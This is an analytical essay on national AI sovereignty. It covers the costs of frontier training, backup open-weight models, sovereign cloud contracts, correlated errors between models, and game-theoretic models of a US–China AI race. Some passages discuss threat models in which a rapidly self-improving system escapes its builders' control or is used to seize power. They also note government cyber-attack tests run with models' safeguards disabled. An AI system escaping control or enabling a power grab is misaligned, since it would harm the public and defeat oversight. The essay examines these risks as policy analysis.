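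A government could also afford the machines needed to run a very large model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 chips. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion, or $30,000–50,000 a chip. At that price, the smallest recommended group would cost about $2–3 million. A government with many thousands of users would need many of these groups, but it could add them gradually.

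Training at the frontier is different because the price keeps rising. Woodward and Rogoyski, using estimates by Epoch AI, say that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a frontier run would cost between 4 and about 12 times as much after two years. A government that wanted one frontier run a year for five years would pay a total of between 31 and about 210 times the cost of the first run.

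Better methods offset part of this. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so it falls to an eighth over two years. The government's fixed budget therefore buys a better model each year, but the leaders benefit from the same methods and also spend more. At these rates, their effective compute grows by a factor of 5.7 to 9.9 a year. If the government started level with the leaders and used new methods equally well, its best model after two years would match what they had ten to thirteen months earlier. Cheaper chips would shorten the lag a little.

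A year-old model is useful for many purposes, and a rich state such as Britain or Japan could pay for one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that a model at the late-2027 frontier will cost $1–3 billion. Money is only part of the problem, though. Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, yet its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Frontiers. Experienced researchers are scarce, and a large electricity connection can take years. Britain's main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about five megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

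The cost figures deserve some scepticism because Woodward and Rogoyski published their paper in August 2026 without peer review and took several of the estimates from consultancy websites. They note that growth in frontier computing may be slowing as power, capital and data run short. If costs rose by only 50 per cent a year, a budget that covered one full training run would still cover 44 per cent of a run two years later, and a patient government could stay much closer to the frontier.

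How much the lag matters depends on the task. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open model, with leading closed models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same performance from them. A ministry could manage well with Kimi K3 for sorting alerts or reviewing code, but it would be at a disadvantage against an attacker with a better model.

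### What a national programme can buy

Resilience is the most solid benefit of a national AI programme. A ministry that stores the weights of a good model and owns the chips to run it can keep working when a foreign service becomes unavailable, even if the work gets slower or worse. That is enough for most purposes, because governments need a backup model much more often than they need the best one.

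Another strong argument for national programmes is that they can serve local languages and draw on local knowledge. Large companies have little reason to perfect a model for a language with few paying customers. Singapore's government developed SEA-LION, which does better on Indonesian languages than the leading corporate models. In Switzerland, the canton of Ticino adapted the publicly funded Apertus model to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. Apertus is far from the frontier, but the canton can use it without sending those documents abroad. Some governments also object to the content of foreign models' answers. South Korea's push for its own models gained strength after GPT-4 described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea controls, as disputed with Japan. A national model can give the government's preferred answer,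 but this has drawbacks for citizens who want to read the other side.

Defenders of national programmes also hope for bargaining power. American developers are short of compute, so a country that hosts a lot of it has something they need. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. AI Frontiers argues that Europe should build data centres quickly, both for its own use and so that American companies would suffer if the US government cut Europe off. Some countries already have similar leverage. The Netherlands makes the essential lithography machines, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the chip industry.

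I expect hosting to bring less power than its advocates hope. In June, Anthropic had to comply wherever its models ran, so a data centre in Lyon would have lost them at the same moment as one in Ohio. The government went ahead even though American companies also lost revenue from the shutdown. A host country could threaten to give the chips to somebody else, but it would then need a frontier model to run on them. Lithography machines are better leverage because the American industry can't replace them, though withholding them would damage the Netherlands' most valuable company.

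Assured access to foreign models is the benefit that national programmes are least able to provide. Owning a backup model reduces the harm from a cut-off but doesn't prevent one. Even before the directive, the EU got access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mostly diplomatic, because nothing it can buy alone would guarantee its supply of American frontier models.

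### Sovereignty bought from foreign companies

Many governments pursue AI sovereignty by buying products from the companies they want to depend on less. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in "sovereign" clouds, language models and AI factories (data centres built around the supplier's chips). In a 2024 investor presentation, Nvidia mapped its sovereign AI projects around the world. Yew and colleagues worry that sellers end up defining sovereignty as something they can sell.

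The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four meanings of sovereignty. A state can control what crosses its borders, exercise effective authority at home, keep outsiders out of its decisions, or have other states recognise it as an equal. An AI product can provide one of these without the others. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud, for example, gives the government control over what crosses the border by keeping its data inside the emirate. But Oracle operates the cloud with Nvidia's chips, so two American companies, and any US official with power over them, still have influence inside the emirate.

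Yew and colleagues compare sovereign cloud contracts to Middle Eastern oil concessions before nationalisation. In the first half of the twentieth century, American and British companies signed concessions that gave them exclusive rights over oil-bearing land. The host states kept formal sovereignty and received payments, while foreigners ran the industry their economies depended on. A government that signs a long contract for a sovereign cloud could be in a similar position, with public services built around a system that only the supplier knows how to maintain.

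When Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, it had wells but few tankers and no foreign customers. The big companies boycotted its oil, exports almost stopped, and in 1953 a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister who had nationalised the industry. Saudi Arabia did better by buying Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980, while the company kept its foreign experts and trained Saudis to replace them. A state that seized a foreign-run data centre today would be closer to Iran's position, since it would have the chips but not the engineers, spare parts or next generation of hardware. This supports Yew and colleagues' recommendation to measure how much technology a project transfers. A simple test is whether local staff could run the system for a year if the supplier left.

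The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies had to go where the oil was, which eventually gave host governments strong bargaining power. An AI company can put its data centre in another country, so most buyers have much less bargaining power. Chips also go out of date within a few years, while oil in the ground does not deteriorate. On the other hand, unlike oil, an open-weight model can be copied, so a government needs to obtain it only once and can use it for as long as it has working machines.

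The claim that buying from foreign suppliers deepens dependence therefore seems too strong as a general rule. CNAS more carefully describes the usual effect as a shift in dependence from one layer of American technology to another. That shift can be worth paying for, because the US government can stop an online service within hours, but chips already in a Finnish data centre would keep running if it banned new sales. The buyer would have perhaps a few years to find another supplier. A cloud marketed as sovereign but run day to day by a foreign company gives much less protection.

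### Guarantees, spare models and shared capacity

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments combine several imperfect protections instead of trying to build their own frontier developer. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) similarly concludes from the experience of India and the UAE that most nations can't realistically achieve complete sovereignty, but don't have to depend on the United States or China.

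Allies would begin by negotiating access, asking Washington for published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for friendly governments and some remedy if it breaks these commitments. Hospitals and power companies would write notice periods into their contracts where suppliers agree. These terms would have helped in June, when nobody outside the US government seems to have known the order was coming. But they would be hard to enforce against a government that restricted a model without consulting its own other agencies. CNAS urges Washington to offer more predictable access in its own interest, because worried customers will otherwise build systems that avoid American technology.

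Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. In practice, a supplier outside the United States is usually Chinese, and a defence ministry in Europe or Japan is unlikely to accept one. The fallback should be stored on local machines, since a download site can close as easily as an online service. Staff should also practise switching to it, because untested backups tend to fail when needed.

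Open weights are a less secure hedge than they look. Many of the best come from China, whose government could tell companies to stop publishing them. In July 2026, reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models led 179 founders and companies to write to the administration in protest. Two days later, a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta defended open weights, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Neither government can delete a copy that a ministry already has, but at the pace of progress in 2026, that copy would be well behind the frontier within a year.

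Small countries can share the cost of computing hardware. The EU already does this through EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers jointly with member states, and the UAE is financing a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. AI Frontiers suggests going further by following the example of the Eurofighter, with several governments pooling their procurement to get something none could afford alone. Sharing the capacity to run models is easier than developing frontier models together, because the partners don't have to agree on what to train or who may keep the result. They would still have to agree on who gets priority, and that agreement would be strained if a cyberattack hit all of them in the same week.

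Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-assisted attacks they reviewed mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think that for a country with little money, a pound spent on fixing these weaknesses almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

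## What it means for AI systems to be built in separate national silos

A ministry that keeps a backup AI model gains little if the backup fails at the same time as the original. Whether they fail together depends on what they share. Two countries' AI systems can differ in their chips, software tools, data, models and technical standards, and in the interfaces between AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own). The United States and China have separated further than any other pair of countries, but they still share something in each of these areas.

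| Layer | Separate today | Still shared |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Huawei and other Chinese designers supply a growing part of China's market | Many Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips |
| Software tools | Huawei's CANN does for its chips what CUDA does for Nvidia's | Both work with PyTorch, an open-source toolkit that began at Meta |
| Data | Chinese law restricts the export of important data | The public web; DeepSeek has trained on Common Crawl, an American non-profit's archive of it |
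| Models | OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China | Most models have the same basic design, and anyone can download Chinese open-weight models |
| Agent interfaces | Agents in China connect to Chinese payment and messaging apps | Alibaba and Tencent support the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created |
| Standards | China has had a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content since September 2025 | Both countries sit on the international standards committee for AI |

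AI software is only partly split along national lines. Every AI chip needs a library of kernels, small programs carefully tuned to carry out operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. An engineer who has spent months tuning kernels for Nvidia's CUDA platform has to redo much of that work for Huawei's CANN. But most developers write in PyTorch, which handles the common operations on either company's chips. Trained weights are numbers, so a model trained on Nvidia chips can run on Huawei's, sometimes after being converted to a number format those chips support. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model in September 2025, Huawei supported it the same day.

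A country can also store its data at home and still depend on foreign companies to run the systems that hold it. In *Sovereign AI* (2025), Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation, which means storing data at home, from data sovereignty, which means controlling the systems that store and process it. For example, Oracle, a US company, helps run Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud.

People who speak of competing AI "architectures" usually mean competing supply chains and rules, which differ much more than the models themselves. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer predicts the next token by weighing up the earlier ones, a process called attention. South Korea's A.X K1 and China's Kimi K2.5, both from early 2026, and France's Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, are all transformers that use only a small part of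 their weights for each token, an arrangement called a mixture of experts. Mistral Large 3 closely follows a design that DeepSeek had published a year earlier. Some newer models depart from this pattern, but these differences don't divide by country. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 both replace much of the attention with methods that need less computation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their best models for outsiders to compare their designs.

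Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that national models must diverge. They score a model on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, and weight each score by how much the model's users care about it. A European bank might put 35 per cent of the weight on trust, while a Silicon Valley start-up might put 45 per cent on capability. They claim that if the weights differ enough, the best models must differ too, which would make sovereign AI a mathematical necessity.

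Baciak and colleagues assume most of what they set out to prove. Their proof requires a constant to be greater than zero, which amounts to assuming that different weights always favour different models. But a model that beats its rivals on all four measures is the best choice under any weights. The weights are also illustrative, since the paper leaves measurement to later work. A country with unusual needs can often adapt someone else's model, as the city of Rio de Janeiro did with Qwen.

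Separate systems can work together if they use the same interfaces. DeepSeek accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can often switch between the two by changing a web address and an access key. The Model Context Protocol similarly standardises how programs describe the tools they offer and how agents call them. Common interfaces make a backup model much easier to use, but only if its provider allows access. Anthropic, for example, bars companies under Chinese control from using its models. A flaw in popular software for a shared interface could also expose agents in China and the United States at once.

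### A formal model of sovereignty and openness

Singh and Sengupta use a simple economic model to ask how open a country should be. A planner divides a budget among four "pillars": data (D), compute (C), control over models (M), and norms (N), which means building local languages and values into AI systems. Each pillar has a score from 0 to 1, and each extra rupee adds less to the score than the last. Control over models also gets a bonus of θ × D × C, so data and compute are worth more together. If D is 0.8 and C is 0.2, their product is 0.16, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. The weighted average of the four scores is the country's sovereignty, S.

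Openness, O, runs from 0 for complete isolation to 1 for a country that is fully connected to foreign research, models and cloud services. Its benefits are g ln(1 + kO), which grow more slowly as O rises, and its risks are pO, which grow in proportion. The planner maximises

W = αS + (1 − α)g ln(1 + kO) − λpO

where α is the importance of sovereignty relative to the benefits of openness, and λ is the country's sensitivity to risk. The best level of openness is the point where a little more of it would add as much risk as benefit:

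O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

If the answer is below 0 or above 1, the planner chooses 0 or 1.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that most countries should choose an intermediate level of openness, which they call managed interdependence. The formula supports this only for some values of g, k, λ and p, none of which they estimate. Other values support policies ranging from complete openness to isolation. Suppose α is 0.7 (their figure for India), g is 1 and k is 10. If λp is 0.5, the best openness is 0.5. If λp is 0.25, India should open completely, and if λp is 3, India should isolate itself.

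The spending rule has a similar weakness. Under it, the planner funds each pillar until the next rupee would add equally to sovereignty in all four, and stops when the gain no longer justifies the cost of raising the money. Singh and Sengupta take that cost from a 1987 estimate that a rupee of Indian public money costs society 1.54 to 2.17 rupees. Dividing by an α of 0.7 gives a hurdle of 2.2 to 3.1. They assume the 0.7, and an α of 0.5 would raise the hurdle to between 3.1 and 4.3. A bigger problem is that the cost is in rupees while sovereignty is an index with no money value, so an official can't use the hurdle to decide whether to build a data centre.

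Singh and Sengupta's advice to India is sensible, but it doesn't depend on their equations. They recommend that India keep importing chips and joining foreign research, while running sensitive public services at home and writing exit terms into its cloud contracts. They also recommend adapting models for health, farming and welfare before trying to build a frontier model. India should, they argue, plan data and compute together, for instance by keeping its public chips busy more than 75 per cent of the time and giving over 40 per cent of booked hours to work with Indian-language data. When they wrote, India did not regularly publish how much its public chips were used.

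Singh and Sengupta think Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates care more about sovereignty, can raise money more cheaply and gain more from combining data with compute. In the formula, a higher α means less openness, yet both countries work closely with American companies. The formula fits this only if their risk from openness is low. In the example above, raising α from 0.7 to 0.9 while keeping openness at 0.5 requires λp to fall by two-thirds. Singh and Sengupta suggest that agreements such as the one between the Emirati firm G42 and Microsoft, which came with assurances between governments, reduce the risk, but they don't measure by how much.

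The model also leaves out two features of real dependence. In the model, a rupee spent on compute adds the same amount to sovereignty whether it buys Indian or American chips. It also assumes that the planner chooses how open the country is, whereas in June 2026 the US government made that choice for every foreign user of two Anthropic models.

### Diversity as a defence

The best argument for separate systems is that they might not all fail at once. If hospitals, banks and ministries everywhere relied on one model, a single flaw could affect all of them on the same day. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal version of this argument to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent judgements would, because its users' mistakes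 are correlated.

How much a second system helps depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first system's. If two models each get 10 per cent of cases wrong and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 per cent of cases. If they err on exactly the same cases, that figure is 10 per cent, and the second model adds no protection.

Models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came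 from different companies and had different designs.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right about 92 per cent of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n judges with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to 3/2.12, or about 1.4, independent judges.

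Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three best models alone. A government that pairs a frontier model with a weaker national one may face the same trade-off, because the weaker model can catch some errors that another frontier model would miss but also adds many of its own.

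Some of this correlation may arise because some questions are hard for every system. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data after estimating how difficult each question was. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. Building another system in a different country won't help with questions that are hard for any system.

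However, Jo and colleagues have to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the question as hard instead of detecting a shared flaw. They demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone, which seemed almost unrelated until other companies' models were added. Hossain and colleagues partly avoided the problem by using small open-weight models to measure difficulty for the frontier models. On their main set of questions, the correlation between frontier models hardly changed. That is fairly good evidence of shared flaws, although small models may not capture every kind of difficulty that matters.

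Different models need not make the same errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 within a group of weaker models. The correlation for any one pair depends heavily on the task.

### Are national models independent?

Most of these comparisons involve American companies, which hire from the same pool of researchers and serve many of the same customers. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese models are more independent on some subjects, mainly Chinese language and politics, but not in general.

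*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested three American models and DeepSeek-V3 on ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. Each model answered 74 to 82 per cent of the questions correctly, and their biases were nearly the same in direction and size. DeepSeek-V3's Chinese origin made no obvious difference.

Chinese models even resemble American ones in their values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two surveys of moral attitudes to ten models from each country and compared their answers with those of thousands of people. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the Chinese government requires its country's models to embody socialist values. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, only slightly reduced the gap. One survey is weak evidence, because even the average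 Chinese answers were slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of other Chinese people. The other survey separated the two populations properly, and there a model's country of origin mattered about a tenth as much as the general lean towards American answers.

Similarity scores can overstate how much models from different countries have in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how alike different models' answers to open-ended requests were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with a Chinese Qwen model, so its answers were about as similar to the American model's as to the Chinese one's. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers expressing different ideas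 also scored above 0.8 if they responded to the same request. After allowing for this, some excess similarity remained, though much less than the raw scores imply.

The clearest national differences are in slang and politics, as one would expect. In *CIBuzzBench* (2026), a test of Chinese internet slang, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly went wrong by choosing an English phrase with a similar use but a different meaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen models more often translated too literally. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) tested what models say about peoples who live on both sides of a border, and found one politically shaped type of error only in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, not in the Gemini and Claude models it tested. An American model could help a user spot that error, and a Chinese model might expose political errors in American models, but neither would help much with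 the mistakes about writing systems.

Shared training data is one likely reason for the resemblance. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this is built into the measure, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models were also overconfident on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed, though Spiro could compare only five topics, so this is suggestive at best. But if models inherit their errors from human writing, two national programmes that train on the same writing will reproduce the same errors, even if each collects it independently.

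Developers also use a practice called distillation, in which they send a strong model many questions and train a new model to reproduce its answers, including the wrong ones. The developer owns the new model's weights, but many of the model's tendencies come from the old one. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews studies which found that training on such synthetic text makes models' outputs less varied. American officials accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and if they are right, China's AI development is less independent than it appears. Jiang and colleagues offer distillation and web data as possible explanations for the overlap between the two countries' models, but nobody has yet shown how much each contributes.

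A national model adapted from an existing open-weight model is even more closely related to that model. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama, one of which could also read images, and found that they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Those versions are probably more alike than most national adaptations, which add a good deal of local text, but many national models began with Llama. Llama-based models with separate weights, controlled by different governments, may still have nearly the same blind spots.

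Undisclosed connections are harder to find. In the same data, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public explanation. A buyer who relied on developers' names would have counted the two models as independent.

Testing models is a better guide to whether they will fail together than knowing which country built them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers with ordinary file-compression software, which saves more space by compressing two answers together if they contain similar sequences. After a correction for how often each character appeared, even the least similar pairs of models shared more wrong answers on ten unrelated tests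 than chance would produce, but their excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. Whether two models' answers differed in meaning predicted almost nothing. This is a correlation, and nobody has yet shown that choosing backup models this way prevents failures. But the method needs no access to the weights, so a ministry could use it to shortlist models and then count how often they fail together on its own work.

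Two models with unrelated errors can still fail at the same time if they run on the same infrastructure. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined user-reported failures of open-weight models. Faults in the surrounding hardware and software, or in how users had set up the model, accounted for 74 per cent of failures with Llama, 73 per cent with Qwen and 58 per cent with DeepSeek. A hospital that runs an American and a Chinese model on the same servers, with the same drivers, is protected against very few of these faults.

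## Racing and distrust between national programmes

Separate national programmes can also make one another more dangerous. A government that can't see inside a rival's programme has to guess what it is for, and a wrong guess can lead it to arm against a threat that doesn't exist. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. Suppose a country moves its best models onto military networks to keep spies away from the weights. Its neighbour sees a civilian laboratory move into the defence ministry and does the same with its own. The moves protect both countries' models better but leave each government knowing less about what the other is building.

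In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell which one a state is preparing for. AI clearly meets the second condition. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and the data centre looks the same from a satellite either way.

### How Washington and Beijing read each other's oversight

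According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger of soft nationalisation is that the United States and China each interpret the other's version of it as militarisation. Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of the company's engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's principles obstruct national security. American analysts often conclude from the way Beijing steers its AI companies that it has already effectively nationalised them. The Cairo Review considers both readings incomplete, because both governments are struggling to control a commercial technology that also has military uses.

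Safety tests can look threatening from abroad. US officials see the NSA's classified tests and the government's early access to new models as a precaution, but to Chinese officials they look like a way to give hacking tools early to an agency that breaks into Chinese networks. That suspicion is reasonable, given the NSA's reported use of Mythos. China's plan for a national system to monitor and dispatch compute invites similar suspicion. Chinese officials may want it mainly to stop data centres standing idle, but an American analyst can see it as a way to send every chip to one military project.

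The Cairo Review expected Beijing to see the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 in this light too, with little interest in whether the model was unsafe. Leaders of American companies add to the suspicion when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. Chinese officials who assume that the companies work closely with the US government can take such comparisons as signs of government intent. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison and points out that people use his chips for video games and medical imaging. He also wants to sell those chips in China, but the Cairo Review agrees with him that the comparison can be self-fulfilling.

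It criticises Dario Amodei on similar grounds. He argues both that advanced AI needs strict safety rules and that democracies should keep a decisive lead over China. A Chinese official who hears both claims has some reason to treat the first as a cover for the second.

The Cairo Review does not name any of the Chinese analysts it describes, so its account is better evidence of how the misreading works than of how many officials share it.

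### When restraint pays

A simple example separates the effects of trust from those of ambition. The United States and China each decide whether to restrain their AI programme or race. The numbers below are illustrative ratings of how good each outcome is for a government overall, counting its security, its economy and the risk of an accident or a war.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
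| United States restrains | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| United States races | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

A state that restrains itself while its rival races gets a payoff of 0 because it ends up at its rival's mercy. A state that races alone gets only 3, less than it would get from mutual restraint, because it may not be able to control its rushed system and its frightened rival may attack before the system is ready.

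If p is the chance that the rival restrains itself, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when p is above two thirds. If each government put the chance at 60 per cent, both would race even though both would prefer that neither did, which game theorists call a trust dilemma.

Now suppose that racing alone pays 5, because the government is confident of controlling what it builds and expects victory to end the rivalry for good. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, so this is a prisoner's dilemma that trust can't solve. An agreement could still work if breaking it carried a penalty large enough to reduce the payoff from racing alone to below 4.

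Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how good it would be to win alone.

### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that winning the race alone would be bad for the winner, starting from two assumptions that advocates of a race already make. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states know this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman examine what would follow if both assumptions were true, without defending either.

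Racing between national programmes creates a high risk of war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could retaliate even after a surprise attack. A superintelligence that could find submarines or disable missiles would remove that protection. A rival that feared this might choose to destroy the developer's data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but the rival could hope that a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional missiles would not escalate.

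Katzke and Futerman consider three ways for a state to race without much risk of this. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could hide the project, though the electricity, buildings, chips and researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals could think they might still win, which implies a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

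China could erase the American lead by stealing the weights of an American superintelligence, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal them. Housing the whole programme at one heavily guarded site would make theft harder but would give an attacker a single target. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

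A state that avoids war must still control the AI it has built. Advocates of a race assume that this AI could defeat any army, which would include the army of the state that built it. Such a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own research, because other states could keep up with gradual improvement. This speed makes a loss of control more likely, since control methods that worked on one version may fail on a far more capable one that arrives a few weeks later. A race also encourages governments to move researchers away from work on control.

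Success could also be dangerous, because whoever commanded the system could use it to seize power. An American project meant to protect against China could then end democracy in the United States, especially if the need for speed and secrecy kept the public and Congress out of the decisions.

These arguments are a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly and overturn nuclear deterrence. They are much weaker against someone who wants the United States to keep an ordinary technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman accept is a different policy from racing to superintelligence.

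Katzke and Futerman are less convincing when they claim that states face a trust dilemma. They write as though any non-negligible chance of disaster would make both governments prefer restraint, but governments sometimes accept such risks. They give an example of this themselves. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds the system.

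An agreement would change this decision only if it made the United States more than 90 per cent sure that China would restrain itself. The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman give elsewhere imply a much lower threshold. A state gets 10 if both sides restrain themselves, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains itself while its rival races (their table matches their text only if it lists the second player's payoff first). With these payoffs, a state should restrain itself if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will.

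The two results differ so much because a state on the verge of success doesn't expect a close race. Inspections good enough for two evenly matched rivals might not satisfy a leading state in its last few months of work. The example leaves out the risks of war and tyranny. If the United States put those risks at more than ten percentage points combined, it would prefer restraint even if the chance of Chinese cheating remained at 20 per cent.

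### How competition erodes precautions

Governments can also race more or less recklessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

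A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for hostility. A team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a Chinese victory in this second way.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. Suppose a team gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than watching a rival win. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

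se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the answer is above 1, every team takes full precautions. With five fully hostile teams and a μ of 2, each chooses a safety level of 2/5, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 2, meaning that skill can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping all precautions does, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

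| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and e, so the percentages are more useful for comparison than as forecasts. More teams and more hostility both raise the risk, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of one's own and rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay in front.

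Some of these effects reverse under other conditions. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, extra teams can make the contest slightly safer. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak. When skill matters little and hostility is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's skill level than just their own.

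Armstrong and colleagues' model is not a good reason for governments to keep inspectors out. Teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas an inspector could also report whether a rival was taking precautions. Unlike governments, the teams also can't make agreements or attack each other. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### The case for a decisive lead

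The model also gives a reason to get far ahead, because the danger is greatest near parity. When every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead in skill divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A fully hostile leader that is ahead by 0.25 takes a quarter of full precautions and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it is ahead by 1, it can take full precautions and still win, because its rivals can't overtake it even by abandoning all of theirs.

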